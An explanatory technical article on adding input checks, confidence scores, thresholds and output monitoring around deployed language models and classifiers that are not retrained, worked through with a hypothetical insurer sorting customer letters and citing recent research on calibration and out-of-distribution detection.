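# Confidence Scores, Input Checks and Output Monitoring for Deployed AI Models That Are Not Retrained

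## What can be added to a model without retraining it?

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input into an output. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine which output each input produces. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a mapping from text to text with weights θ. Training adjusts θ, but many organisations never train the models they use. A hospital may rent a language model over the internet, with the weights stored on the supplier's machines. A bank may own a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories) that passed an approval two years ago and that nobody may now change. Both have a frozen model, meaning a deployed model whose weights the operator does not change.

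The operator can add input checks, scores, output checks, thresholds, actions and logs around the frozen model. Together these make up the control layer. A threshold is the score at which the system handles a case differently, for instance by sending it to a person instead of delivering the answer.

### What stays fixed and what can still be fitted

Only θ is frozen. The operator can fit several smaller things to data, and the smallest is the threshold itself, a single number. Next comes a calibration map, a function that turns a raw score into one that agrees better with the observed share of right answers. A common form, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number T. It takes the log-odds z of the raw score, divides by T and converts back:

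p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Setting T = 2 lowers a raw score of 0.99 to about 0.91 and one of 0.95 to about 0.81, without changing their order. A guard model is a much larger addition. It is a separate classifier, with its own weights, that reads inputs or outputs and scores them for rule-breaking. The operator or its supplier can retrain it as often as they like without changing the main model.

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, used nine language models as yes/no classifiers without changing them. In one setup, they gave a model ten paraphrases of the same question and fitted a logistic regression to the ten replies. The regression had only eleven parameters, one weight per reply and a constant. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, this raised a ranking measure, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.799 to 0.952 on a test of whether one sentence follows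 from another. On biomedical questions, the same method lowered the same model's result from 0.943 to 0.790. The fitted layer's score can therefore be better or worse than the frozen model's own, and only labelled cases will show which.

A calibration set is a group of labelled cases kept aside to adjust a score or choose a threshold. Sun and colleagues set aside 30% of their examples for the final test, then used three quarters of the rest to fit the regression and the remaining quarter as a calibration set to fit T. They found that the size of the calibration set, at least 40 examples, limited them more than the amount of data for the regression.

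A model is "frozen" only in the sense that its operator does not retrain it, and its supplier can still change or withdraw it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the interfaces to its models, lists shutdown dates of 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o. The same interface has a "system fingerprint" field, meant to help customers notice changes in the systems that run a model, but OpenAI has marked it as deprecated. An operator chooses a threshold for a particular model, set of instructions and settings. If any of these changes, there is no particular reason to expect the old threshold to be right.

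### The path of one request

A hypothetical insurer uses a bought-in language model to sort customer letters into categories such as claim, complaint, cancellation and change of address. Before each letter reaches the model, software checks whether the scanner produced readable text, whether the letter is in a language the insurer tested, and whether it contains text that looks like instructions to the model. A letter that fails a check may go straight to a clerk. If it passes, the frozen model assigns it a category, and the control layer attaches a score to that category.

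The output check comes next. It may only test whether the category is on the insurer's list. Even this is useful, because OpenAI warns that when a model writes arguments for a piece of software, it does not always produce valid JSON (a standard data format) and may invent parameters. The company tells developers to validate the arguments in their own code. It also offers a stricter mode in which the output must match a format that the developer supplies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, guarantees such a match in its own interface but not in the one it provides for software written for OpenAI's. An output in a valid format can still be wrong, since "complaint" is on the list even when the letter is not a complaint.

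The system then compares the score with the threshold and acts. It has five possible actions:

- Deliver the answer, so that the letter lands in the chosen department.
- Retry, perhaps with a cleaner scan or a differently worded instruction.
- Defer, which means passing the case to a person or to another model.
- Fall back: answer a flagged request with a different, usually less capable, model.
- Block, and return no answer at all.

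For a model that sorts letters, deferral (passing doubtful cases to a person) is the most useful addition. Blocking makes little sense because someone has to read the customer's letter eventually. A public chatbot gets millions of requests and has no staff to review the doubtful ones, so blocking suits it better than deferral.

Last, the system writes a log entry. A useful entry records the input, the model version, the score, the threshold in force at the time, the action taken and, if it is later learned, the correct answer. Without the threshold, an investigator cannot tell whether a wrong letter passed a strict threshold or a loose one.

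The parts don't have to run as separate programs. An OpenAI customer can have both the request and the answer moderated in a single call, choosing "score" or "block" for each. The result includes a number for each category of forbidden content, and the operator can set its own threshold on those numbers, whereas "block" presumably leaves the threshold to OpenAI. The moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of a result, so the operator should set a rule in advance for handling unchecked letters.

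### What the operator can see

How good a score can be depends on what the frozen model gives out, and there are roughly three levels of access.

At the lowest level of access, the operator sees only the text of the answer. The operator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or have a guard model check the text. Stated confidence scores tend to be coarse. Across 25 pairings of model and test, Sun and colleagues found that these scores had between one and thirteen distinct levels at which an operator could set a threshold, with a median of six. An insurer that wants to automate exactly 70% of its letters may therefore find that no threshold achieves this.

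The middle level adds token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and then picking one. Suppliers report these probabilities as natural logarithms ("logprobs"), so 0 means certainty, −0.01 about 99% and −0.69 about 50%. If the model writes "complaint", the operator can see that word's probability and which word was second most likely, so a single call gives a finely graded score.

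With the highest level of access, the operator can read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. It can then fit a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict, say, whether the answer is wrong. This doesn't change the model's weights. Yang and colleagues include probing internal representations among the established ways of studying a language model. In practice, the operator needs to run the model on machines it controls, so the model must be its own or have published weights.

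Commercial suppliers have recently been giving customers less access to their models. OpenAI nominally returns the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. It reports −9999 for a chosen token outside the top 20, a placeholder that will badly distort any average that includes it. But in *Using GPT-6*, the guide to its current models, OpenAI tells developers to remove the request for log-probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before answering, to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, do not. An insurer that wants token probabilities from OpenAI's newest family therefore has to use one of the first three with reasoning turned off. That may be acceptable for sorting letters, and OpenAI recommends Luna for focused, high-volume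 tasks. The response does not include internal activations for any model.

Google gave customers access to log-probabilities from its Gemini models and later withdrew it. In 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, and named confident classification as one use. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explained how to request between 1 and 20 candidates, but the newer version omits the passage. In the Google developer forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user whose classifier had worked until that day reported that the service now rejected the request as unsupported. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether this was a bug or a decision. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, said that the system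 was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. Users disagree about the older Gemini 2.5. J_Kvt found that it still returned them, while a user in the other thread wrote that it had stopped.

LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, was similarly told that the omission of log-probabilities from Google's newer Interactions API was intended. The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reports that this API is now the default, though the old one still works. Google Cloud still lists an average log-probability among the fields of a response, so an operator should send a test request before building anything on a documented field.

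Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its page on compatibility with OpenAI's software, describes the log-probability field for Claude as always empty. According to an older edition of the page, each call could also return only one answer, so an operator who wanted ten samples to compare had to make ten calls. Sun and colleagues report that seven of their nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, gave no log-probabilities.

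The safe assumption is therefore that a control layer around a leading commercial model will get only text from it. The forum threads also show that a supplier can remove the input that every threshold depends on from one day to the next, while the model keeps answering as before.

### Confidence scores and risk scores

A control layer handles two kinds of score. A confidence score should rise with the chance that the answer is right, and a risk score should rise with the chance that an input or output breaks a rule. The category scores from OpenAI's moderation are risk scores in practice. A risk score is not simply an inverted confidence score, because both can be high at once. For example, the insurer's model may be quite sure, and correct, that a letter is a complaint, but if the letter also threatens a member of staff, it should get a high risk score as well as a high confidence score.

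Raising the threshold also has opposite effects for the two scores. With a confidence score, the system delivers when the score is at or above the threshold, so raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 stops more cases. With a risk score, the system stops a case when the score is at or above the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops more cases. An engineer who is told to "raise the threshold" and does so for the guard model's risk score therefore loosens the system. Describing thresholds as strict or loose is safer, because a strict threshold stops more cases than a loose one with either score.

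Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the system stops, and a false negative is a bad case that it lets through. As in a medical test, "positive" means that the case was flagged. For the insurer, a correctly sorted letter that waits in a clerk's queue is a false positive, and a complaint that lands in the change-of-address pile is a false negative. With the same score, a stricter threshold can reduce false negatives only by risking more false positives.

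Two ratios describe the automatic part of the system:

coverage = cases handled automatically / all cases

selective risk = errors among the cases handled automatically / cases handled automatically

Sun and colleagues call each achievable pair of these an operating point. Choosing a threshold means choosing one of the operating points that the score makes available.

### The insurer's letters in numbers

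Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 letters a day and its model sorts 800 of them wrongly. Clerks have checked every letter from one day, so the insurer knows which ones the model got wrong. The raw confidence scores fall into three bands.

| Raw score | Letters | Mean score | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 6,000 | 0.995 | 120 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 250 | 10.0% |
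| Below 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.90 | 430 | 28.7% |
| All letters | 10,000 | 0.975 | 800 | 8.0% |

The score is useful for ranking the letters, since more than half of the errors are in the lowest band, which holds 15% of the letters. But the score overstates accuracy in the middle band, where its mean is 0.97 and only 90% of the answers are right.

If the insurer delivers every letter whose score reaches the threshold and defers the rest to clerks, it gets the following.

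| Threshold | Coverage | Errors delivered | Selective risk | Letters deferred | Of these, sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 800 | 8.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 370 | 4.4% | 1,500 | 1,070 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 120 | 2.0% | 4,000 | 3,320 |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 more than halves the selective risk but sends the clerks another 2,500 letters. Of these, 250 are wrongly sorted and 2,250 are correctly sorted, so the clerks read nine correctly sorted letters for every additional error they have a chance to catch. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a misdirected letter and the cost of a clerk's time, neither of which is in the table.

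Selective risk also does not measure what happens after deferral. The model makes 800 errors a day whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, the system passes 680 of them to people, who will also make some mistakes.

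## How are inputs checked before the model answers?

A frozen model returns an output for almost any input in the right format. The insurer's model will pick a category for a blank page, a letter in a language nobody tested, or a customer record full of error codes. Input checks catch such cases before anyone relies on the answer. The simplest checks are deterministic, meaning the same input always gets the same result.

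### Rules for fields and formats

A schema is a written list of the fields each record must contain, with each field's type and its allowed range or values. For text, the schema also covers length, language and character encoding (the scheme that turns bytes into letters).

Suppose the insurer's software sends the model each letter with a few details from the customer database. The database fails to respond for one letter, so the software enters its error code, −1, as the number of years the writer has been a customer.

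| Field | Rule | Value received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter text | 20 to 20,000 characters | 1,412 characters | Pass |
| Encoding | No unreadable characters | None found | Pass |
| Language | English or French | English | Pass |
| Policy type | Motor, home, travel or life | Home | Pass |
| Years as customer | Whole number, 0 to 80 | −1 | Fail |

When the check rejects the value −1, the control layer repeats the database lookup and sends the letter to a clerk if the second lookup also fails. Without the check, the model would have used −1 as customer data. The check would not have caught a record that gave 3 years instead of 30, because a schema tests the form of a value, not whether it is correct. The language rule is also less reliable than the others, since it usually depends on a small classifier that can misclassify short or mixed text.

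An engineer can write five such rules by hand, but not thousands. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a system that Breck and colleagues built at Google to find anomalies in the data fed to machine-learning models. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several million gigabytes of data a day. One difficulty they name is that machine-learning software keeps running when data arrives in an unexpected form, so no crash alerts anyone to the problem. Another is that much of the data comes with no schema.

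The open-source version of the system can draft the schema from existing data. It detects faults such as missing values and values outside the expected range, according to the guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Amazon has a similar tool, and *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes how it profiles a large dataset and uses the result to suggest rules.

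A schema learned from past data reproduces the faults in that data. If 2% of last year's records contained −1, the draft schema may accept −1 as normal. It may also reject the record of the first customer to reach 62 years with the insurer, if the longest any customer had stayed before was 61. Somebody who knows the data has to read the suggested rules before they take effect.

### Scores for unusual inputs

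A letter can satisfy every rule and still be unlike anything the model was built for. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different source or population than the training cases. An OOD detector gives each input a score meant to separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

The best-known scores start from the numbers inside a classifier. Its last layer produces one raw number per category, called a logit and written z_k for category k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

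p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, max p_k, and a low value marks the input as unusual. The operator needs only the category probabilities to compute it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random ordinary input scores higher than a random unusual one, which is 50% for guessing. A classifier for small photographs of ten kinds of object reached 95% when the unusual inputs were pictures of scenes.

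One classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, with an AUROC of 90%, which means that a randomly chosen digit would outscore a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. An operator can therefore catch much of the noise by comparing an input's score with the scores of ordinary inputs, but would trust the noise if they read the score as a probability.

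Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

E = −T · log Σ_k e^(z_k/T)

T is usually 1, and a high energy marks the input as unusual. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. For example, logits of 10, 2 and 1 and logits of 4, −4 and −5 both give a largest probability of about 0.9995, but their energies are about −10 and −4. When T = 1, log(max p) = max z + E, where max p is the largest probability, max z is the largest logit and E is the energy. Ordinary inputs tend to have a high largest logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels part of the signal.

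Calculating the energy score requires the model's raw logits. The log-probabilities that some suppliers return can't be used instead, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the formula then gives zero for every input.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed, then measured the share of unusual images that also passed. For an operator, this share is the miss rate, or false negative rate, but papers in this field call it the false positive rate because they count ordinary inputs as the positives. Averaged over six sets of unusual images, it was 51% for softmax and 33% for energy. The gain was uneven, as 53% of texture images still passed with energy, and energy's AUROC was lower than softmax's on two of the six sets.

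Mahalanobis distance works one step earlier in the network. It uses the features h, the activations just before the logits, and measures how far they lie from the nearest category:

D = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of category c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how widely the features spread and how they vary together. With a single feature, D is the square of the number of standard deviations between the value and the mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives D = 9. The operator needs access to the activations, and needs labelled training cases to compute μ_c and Σ.

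*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. In one test, with a threshold that passed 95% of ordinary images, softmax scores caught 32% of pictures of house numbers and the distance alone caught 55%. Slightly altering each input and combining distances from several layers raised the figure to 96%. Few operators of a rented model can use these additions, because they require the model's gradients and some validation examples for weighting the layers.

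The formula assumes that each category's features form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many good models violate this assumption. The check missed 58.2% of unusual images with an image model that had 87.1% accuracy, but 31.3% with one that had 84.5% accuracy. With the first model, the score largely followed the length of the feature vector. A plain black or single-colour picture often produces a short vector, so it can pass as ordinary. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the distance improved results consistently across 44 models. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on this corrected version and reports that it can still be improved.

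### Recent comparisons

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on image classifiers and found no overall winner. On convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, energy and the largest logit did best when the unusual images resembled the training categories. Scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the images became less like those categories. On vision transformers, a newer kind, the best scores were mostly those that test how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed description. Müller and Hein's correction beat the original Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network, but it was rarely among the best scores.

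This is a problem for operators, who cannot know how far the next odd input will be from the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use the geometry of a model's features to predict a shortlist of good scores. This worked between two convolutional networks, but on 47 larger models and on transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas will not solve the problem. A classifier learns only what separates its own categories. One trained to tell trucks from cars does not need to learn what a dog looks like, so it may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog shares some feature with trucks. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537,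 barely above guessing, because the network had put dogs and cats in the same region of its feature space. Across 14 larger image models, scores based on logits missed more than 60% of unusual images on average.

Their result for text was worse. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. A threshold on the uncertainty scores that passed 95% of familiar pairs also passed more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92% from another, where random scores would pass 95% of each.

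Li and colleagues accept that these methods can do reasonably well on standard tests, and that training on many categories generally helps. In their experiments, adding an extra category for "anything else" worked only when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the examples used to train it. A network trained on cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else" flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. The insurer can easily add "none of these" to its language model's list of categories, but it should test the option on the odd letters it actually receives.

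It is also unclear what a large language model's inputs should be compared with, because suppliers seldom publish their training data. The insurer can instead use a separate encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector, to measure each letter's distance from the letters it has tested. This check doesn't require access to the frozen model's activations. Yang and colleagues cite evidence from Llama models that further training on familiar text can improve OOD detection. The insurer could train an encoder it controls in this way, though not the frozen model.

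### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

If a customer cancels her policy in rhyming couplets, her letter will be unlike any in the insurer's test set, but the model will probably sort it correctly. Models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. Sikar, Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, trained a network on 60,000 handwritten digits and then ran it on the same digits. It classified 54 eights as nines. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would have let all 54 through because they came from the training set.

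Uncertainty scores can also fail to separate ordinary inputs from unusual ones. Li and colleagues studied ordinary photographs that contain several objects, where more than one label is correct. The models were uncertain about these photographs, and their scores barely distinguished them from unusual ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Unusual inputs tend to be harder for models. In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that take both pictures and text, the older model GPT-4o scored 86.7 on ordinary inputs and 74.9 and 58.9 on two sets of unusual ones. It is therefore fair to review a case because of an OOD flag, but the flag is a poor reason to block it. If the insurer sends flagged letters to clerks and records what the model would have answered, it will learn whether the flag predicts errors on the letters it receives. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores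 worked best for detecting errors on ordinary inputs.

### Personal data, off-topic requests and hidden instructions

Some checks on text for a language model are for specific content, such as personal data, and have little to do with how unusual the text is. A personal-data check keeps card numbers, health details and similar items from reaching an outside supplier. It usually blacks out those items and lets the rest of the text through.

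The error rate of redaction depends on the kind of item being redacted. Payment-card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and a random 16-digit string has a one-in-ten chance of passing the check. If 1,000 letters a day quote some other 16-digit reference, a rule that looks only for 16 digits will black out all 1,000, while a rule that also tests the check digit will black out about 100. But the stricter rule will miss a real card number if the scanner misreads one of its digits, because the number then fails the check. Names have no check digit, so software has to use context to determine whether "Rose" is a customer or a flower.

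An off-topic check keeps a system to its purpose, for example by stopping an insurance chatbot from giving medical advice. Designers of dialogue systems have used the scores described above to detect off-topic inputs. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) describes using softmax scores with a threshold chosen on validation cases, and *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) favours energy scores. How well these scores work depends on the topics. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 internet discussion groups and tested it on posts from five others, the AUROC was 75%. With 40 news subjects and 12 unfamiliar ones, it was 95%.

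The check for hidden instructions, often done by a guard model, looks for text in a letter or retrieved document that is addressed to the model instead of the reader. It is meant to stop outsiders from directing the system through their documents. Suppose that 10 of the insurer's 10,000 daily letters contain such text, and that the check catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags about 109 letters a day, of which about one in twelve contains such text, and one letter that does still reaches the model. The insurer should therefore also limit what the model can do, for instance by letting it return only a category.

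A system that retrieves documents has more chances to flag harmless text by mistake. If it checks ten passages for every question, and each harmless passage has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 9.6% of harmless questions will trigger at least one flag.

### How false positives add up

The same arithmetic applies to a stack of different checks. If check i wrongly stops a share f_i of harmless inputs, and the checks err independently, together they stop

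1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2) … (1 − f_n)

If five checks each wrongly stop 1% of harmless letters, and their errors are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If all 10,000 letters are harmless, that means 490 stopped letters a day. To keep the total at 1%, the insurer would have to hold each check to about 0.2%. Researchers often set a detector to pass 95% of ordinary inputs, which means it stops the other 5%. Replacing one of the five checks with such a detector would raise the total to 8.7%.

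Real checks are seldom independent. The total false-alarm rate is 1% if all five wrongly stop the same letters and 5% if no letter is wrongly stopped by more than one. Most stacks fall in between, because a letter that one check wrongly stops is often wrongly stopped by others.

Suppose that 1,000 of the letters are handwritten and 9,000 typed, and that each check wrongly stops 9.1% of the handwritten ones and 0.1% of the typed ones, which is still 1% overall. If the checks err independently within each group, the five together wrongly stop about 379 handwritten letters and 45 typed ones. The total falls from 490 to 424, but people who write by hand now have a 38% chance of delay.

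Combined checks also protect less when they tend to catch the same inputs. Five checks that each catch 60% of bad inputs would together catch 99% if they were independent, but only 60% if they all caught the same ones. An operator can measure the overlap by running every check on the same labelled inputs, without stopping after the first flag, and counting the inputs that at least one check flags.

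### Delay

Suppose the insurer's five checks take 1, 5, 20, 40 and 150 milliseconds, and the model takes 1,000. If the checks run one after another and then the model runs, the total is 1,216 milliseconds. If the checks run in parallel before the model, the total is 1,150, because only the slowest check adds to it. If the checks also run in parallel with the model, the total is 1,000, because they all finish before the model does.

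That last arrangement works for an off-topic check but not for a personal-data check, because the letter has already gone to the supplier. It is also unsafe for a model that can take actions, unless the actions wait for the checks. Running checks in series lets a rule that needs little compute stop a letter before a more demanding check starts, but this saves very little when such rules stop only 1% of letters.

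Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores can be computed only after the classifier runs, so they can be used to withhold its answer but not to avoid running it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not measure the delay of their 22 scores, so operators will have to time their own checks. Timeouts add up across checks, as false positives do. If each of the five checks independently times out on 1% of requests, 4.9% of requests will have at least one timeout, whether the checks run in series or in parallel.

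## Where does a confidence score come from?

Suppose a letter has passed the insurer's input checks and the model has labelled it "complaint". The control layer needs a confidence score for that label. It can get one from the model's probabilities, ask the model for one, compare several answers to the same question, or use a small model trained to predict errors from all of these. The first method needs only one call and the last may need twenty or more, but many suppliers no longer provide the probabilities.

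### The probability of a category

For an ordinary classifier, the largest category probability can serve as the confidence score. A language model needs one more step, because it spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. Suppose the insurer asks whether a letter is a complaint, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, with the other 0.10 on words that are neither. Dividing each answer's probability by their total, 0.90, gives 0.80 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No".

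Sun and colleagues built this score for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models in their study that returned log-probabilities. It ranked cases slightly better than the confidence the models stated in words, but between 65% and 94% of cases scored above 0.99. Scores this close together are hard to separate if the system rounds them or allows only fixed threshold steps. Temperature scaling spread them out, which helped when thresholds had to come from a fixed list of 200. The share of cases GPT-4o-mini could handle automatically with an error rate of at most 5% rose from 0–5% to 63–75%. Temperature scaling would not have increased that share in a system that stored exact scores, since it could already place a threshold between 0.9991 and 0.9992. Operators with access to log-probabilities should therefore store them unrounded.

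### Longer answers

If the insurer also asks for a one-sentence summary of each letter, it needs a score for a whole string of tokens. The model's probability for an answer of L tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

P(answer) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L

Every factor is below 1, so long answers score lower than short ones. Five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77, while twenty tokens at 0.95 give 0.36. Length normalisation removes this effect by averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them:

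score = (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_L) / L

Both scores, converted back to probabilities, are now 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and noted that it has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

An average can also hide a low probability on an important token. Suppose nineteen tokens of a summary each have a probability of 0.99 and the last, the amount claimed, has 0.30. The length-normalised score is 0.93, barely below that of an answer with every token at 0.95. Using the lowest token probability as the score would flag the doubtful amount, but it would also flag a harmless choice between "car" and "vehicle", because token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts.

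Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that answer length also distorts the tests researchers use to compare confidence scores. These tests require researchers to identify which answers are right, and many do this with software that measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Some of these measures penalise long answers even when they are correct. A confidence score that also falls as answers get longer will then appear to predict errors when it mostly predicts length.

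Santilli and colleagues compared eight scores under seven ways of marking answers, using four models and four sets of questions. The scores ranked differently depending on the marking method. Counting tokens or characters did well under several of the word-overlap and similarity measures, but came last when a language model marked the answers. The language-model judges agreed most closely with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. If the insurer wants to compare scores on its summaries, it should have clerks mark a sample, and use a judge model for the rest only if it agrees with the clerks.

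*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes a correction that an operator can apply after the scores are computed. The operator fits the trend of score against length on past outputs, then removes that trend from new scores. In tasks such as summarisation, where quality may depend on length, the method also needs labelled cases so that it doesn't remove a useful signal.

The relationship between a score and correctness can even reverse when a model's settings change. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability for the answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. An operator who switched reasoning on and kept the old threshold could therefore deliver the worse answers and defer the better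 ones.

### Confidence stated in words

An operator who sees only a model's text output can ask the model for a confidence score along with the answer, for example "complaint, 0.9". This takes one call and works with any model that follows the requested format.

The number is the model's confidence in the label it chose, which is not always what the operator wants to know. Suppose the insurer asks of each letter, "Is this a complaint?" One letter gets "no, 0.95" and another gets "yes, 0.55". Sorting by the stated numbers would put the first letter at the top of a list of likely complaints. Sun and colleagues therefore convert the stated confidence c into the probability s of a yes:

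s = c if the answer is yes

s = 1 − c if the answer is no

The two letters now have scores of 0.05 and 0.55, so the second ranks higher. The control layer decides whether to deliver an answer using the larger of s and 1 − s, which gives 0.95 and 0.55. The conversion therefore matters when the insurer is searching for complaints, but rarely when it is choosing which answers to trust. Sun and colleagues argue that stated confidence has a bad reputation partly because some evaluations mixed up the two quantities.

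The 2,890 examples came from three sets, the sentence-pair and biomedical problems described earlier and a set of questions about a passage. Testing nine models on three sets gave 27 pairings, but two were excluded because the model's replies were too often malformed.

Stated confidence usually ranked cases well. Its average score was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, though the weakest models scored only about 0.41. But there were few confidence levels (a median of six), and a median of 58% of cases shared the most common one. GPT-4o-mini used just two levels on the sentence problems, and GPT-5-nano gave nearly the same confidence to everything. If 58% of the insurer's letters score exactly 0.95, the insurer must deliver all 5,800 of them or none.

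Asking for confidence scores to three decimal places, rather than fewer, worsened ranking in all six pairings that Sun and colleagues tried. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the ranking measure fell from 0.936 to 0.580. They concluded that the extra digits were noise.

Newer reasoning models have a similar problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as right ones. The clustering persisted in one model after further training that rewarded accurate confidence. That model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.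 Wang and colleagues reduced the clustering by first training the model on a more varied set of confidence values, which is impossible when the weights are frozen.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

The operator can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The resulting score, usually called P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the reply "true". In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first produced several answers. It then received the list, the answer to be judged, and two options, (a) true and (b) false. The score was the probability of "a". The prompt also included up to twenty solved examples to illustrate right and wrong answers.

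This version needs token probabilities. Without them, the operator can ask the model to state the probability in words, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does. The method is then a form of stated confidence and has the same coarse levels.

There is little evidence that self-checking beats the alternatives. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three scores for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the margins of error were too wide to say which score was best.

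### Asking several times

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. How much they vary depends on the sampling temperature, a setting separate from the T in temperature scaling. At zero, the model nearly always repeats itself. At higher settings it more often chooses less likely tokens. The operator draws K answers and computes

agreement = answers that match the most common one / K

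If seven of ten replies say "complaint", the agreement is 0.7. This score is also coarse, because ten queries can produce at most ten different values.

Sun and colleagues got finer scores by collecting a graded number from each of ten queries. Besides the ten paraphrases described earlier, they tried ten narrower questions, each about one feature of the case. For the insurer, these might include "Does the writer describe a bad experience?" and "Does the writer thank the staff?"

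They then combined the ten numbers by averaging them or fitting a logistic regression. Averaging works badly for narrower questions because they can be evidence for opposite answers. For example, a message that expresses thanks is less likely to be a complaint. On the sentence problems, the average of the narrower questions scored 0.462 on the ranking measure, while the regression scored 0.912 by giving some questions negative weights.

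Altogether the study compared seven constructions:

- stated confidence, converted as above;
- the average for the paraphrases;
- the average for the narrower questions;
- a regression on the paraphrases;
- a regression on the narrower questions;
- that last regression after temperature scaling;
- the best three of the ten narrower questions, chosen with more labelled information than an operator would normally use, as an estimate of what was possible.

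With temperature scaling, the regression on the narrower questions had a median of 228 levels, and its most common level held only 3% of cases. The insurer could then automate almost exactly 70% of its letters. Adding random noise to stated confidence also creates more levels, but it did not improve coverage in 17 of the 18 pairings where Sun and colleagues tried it.

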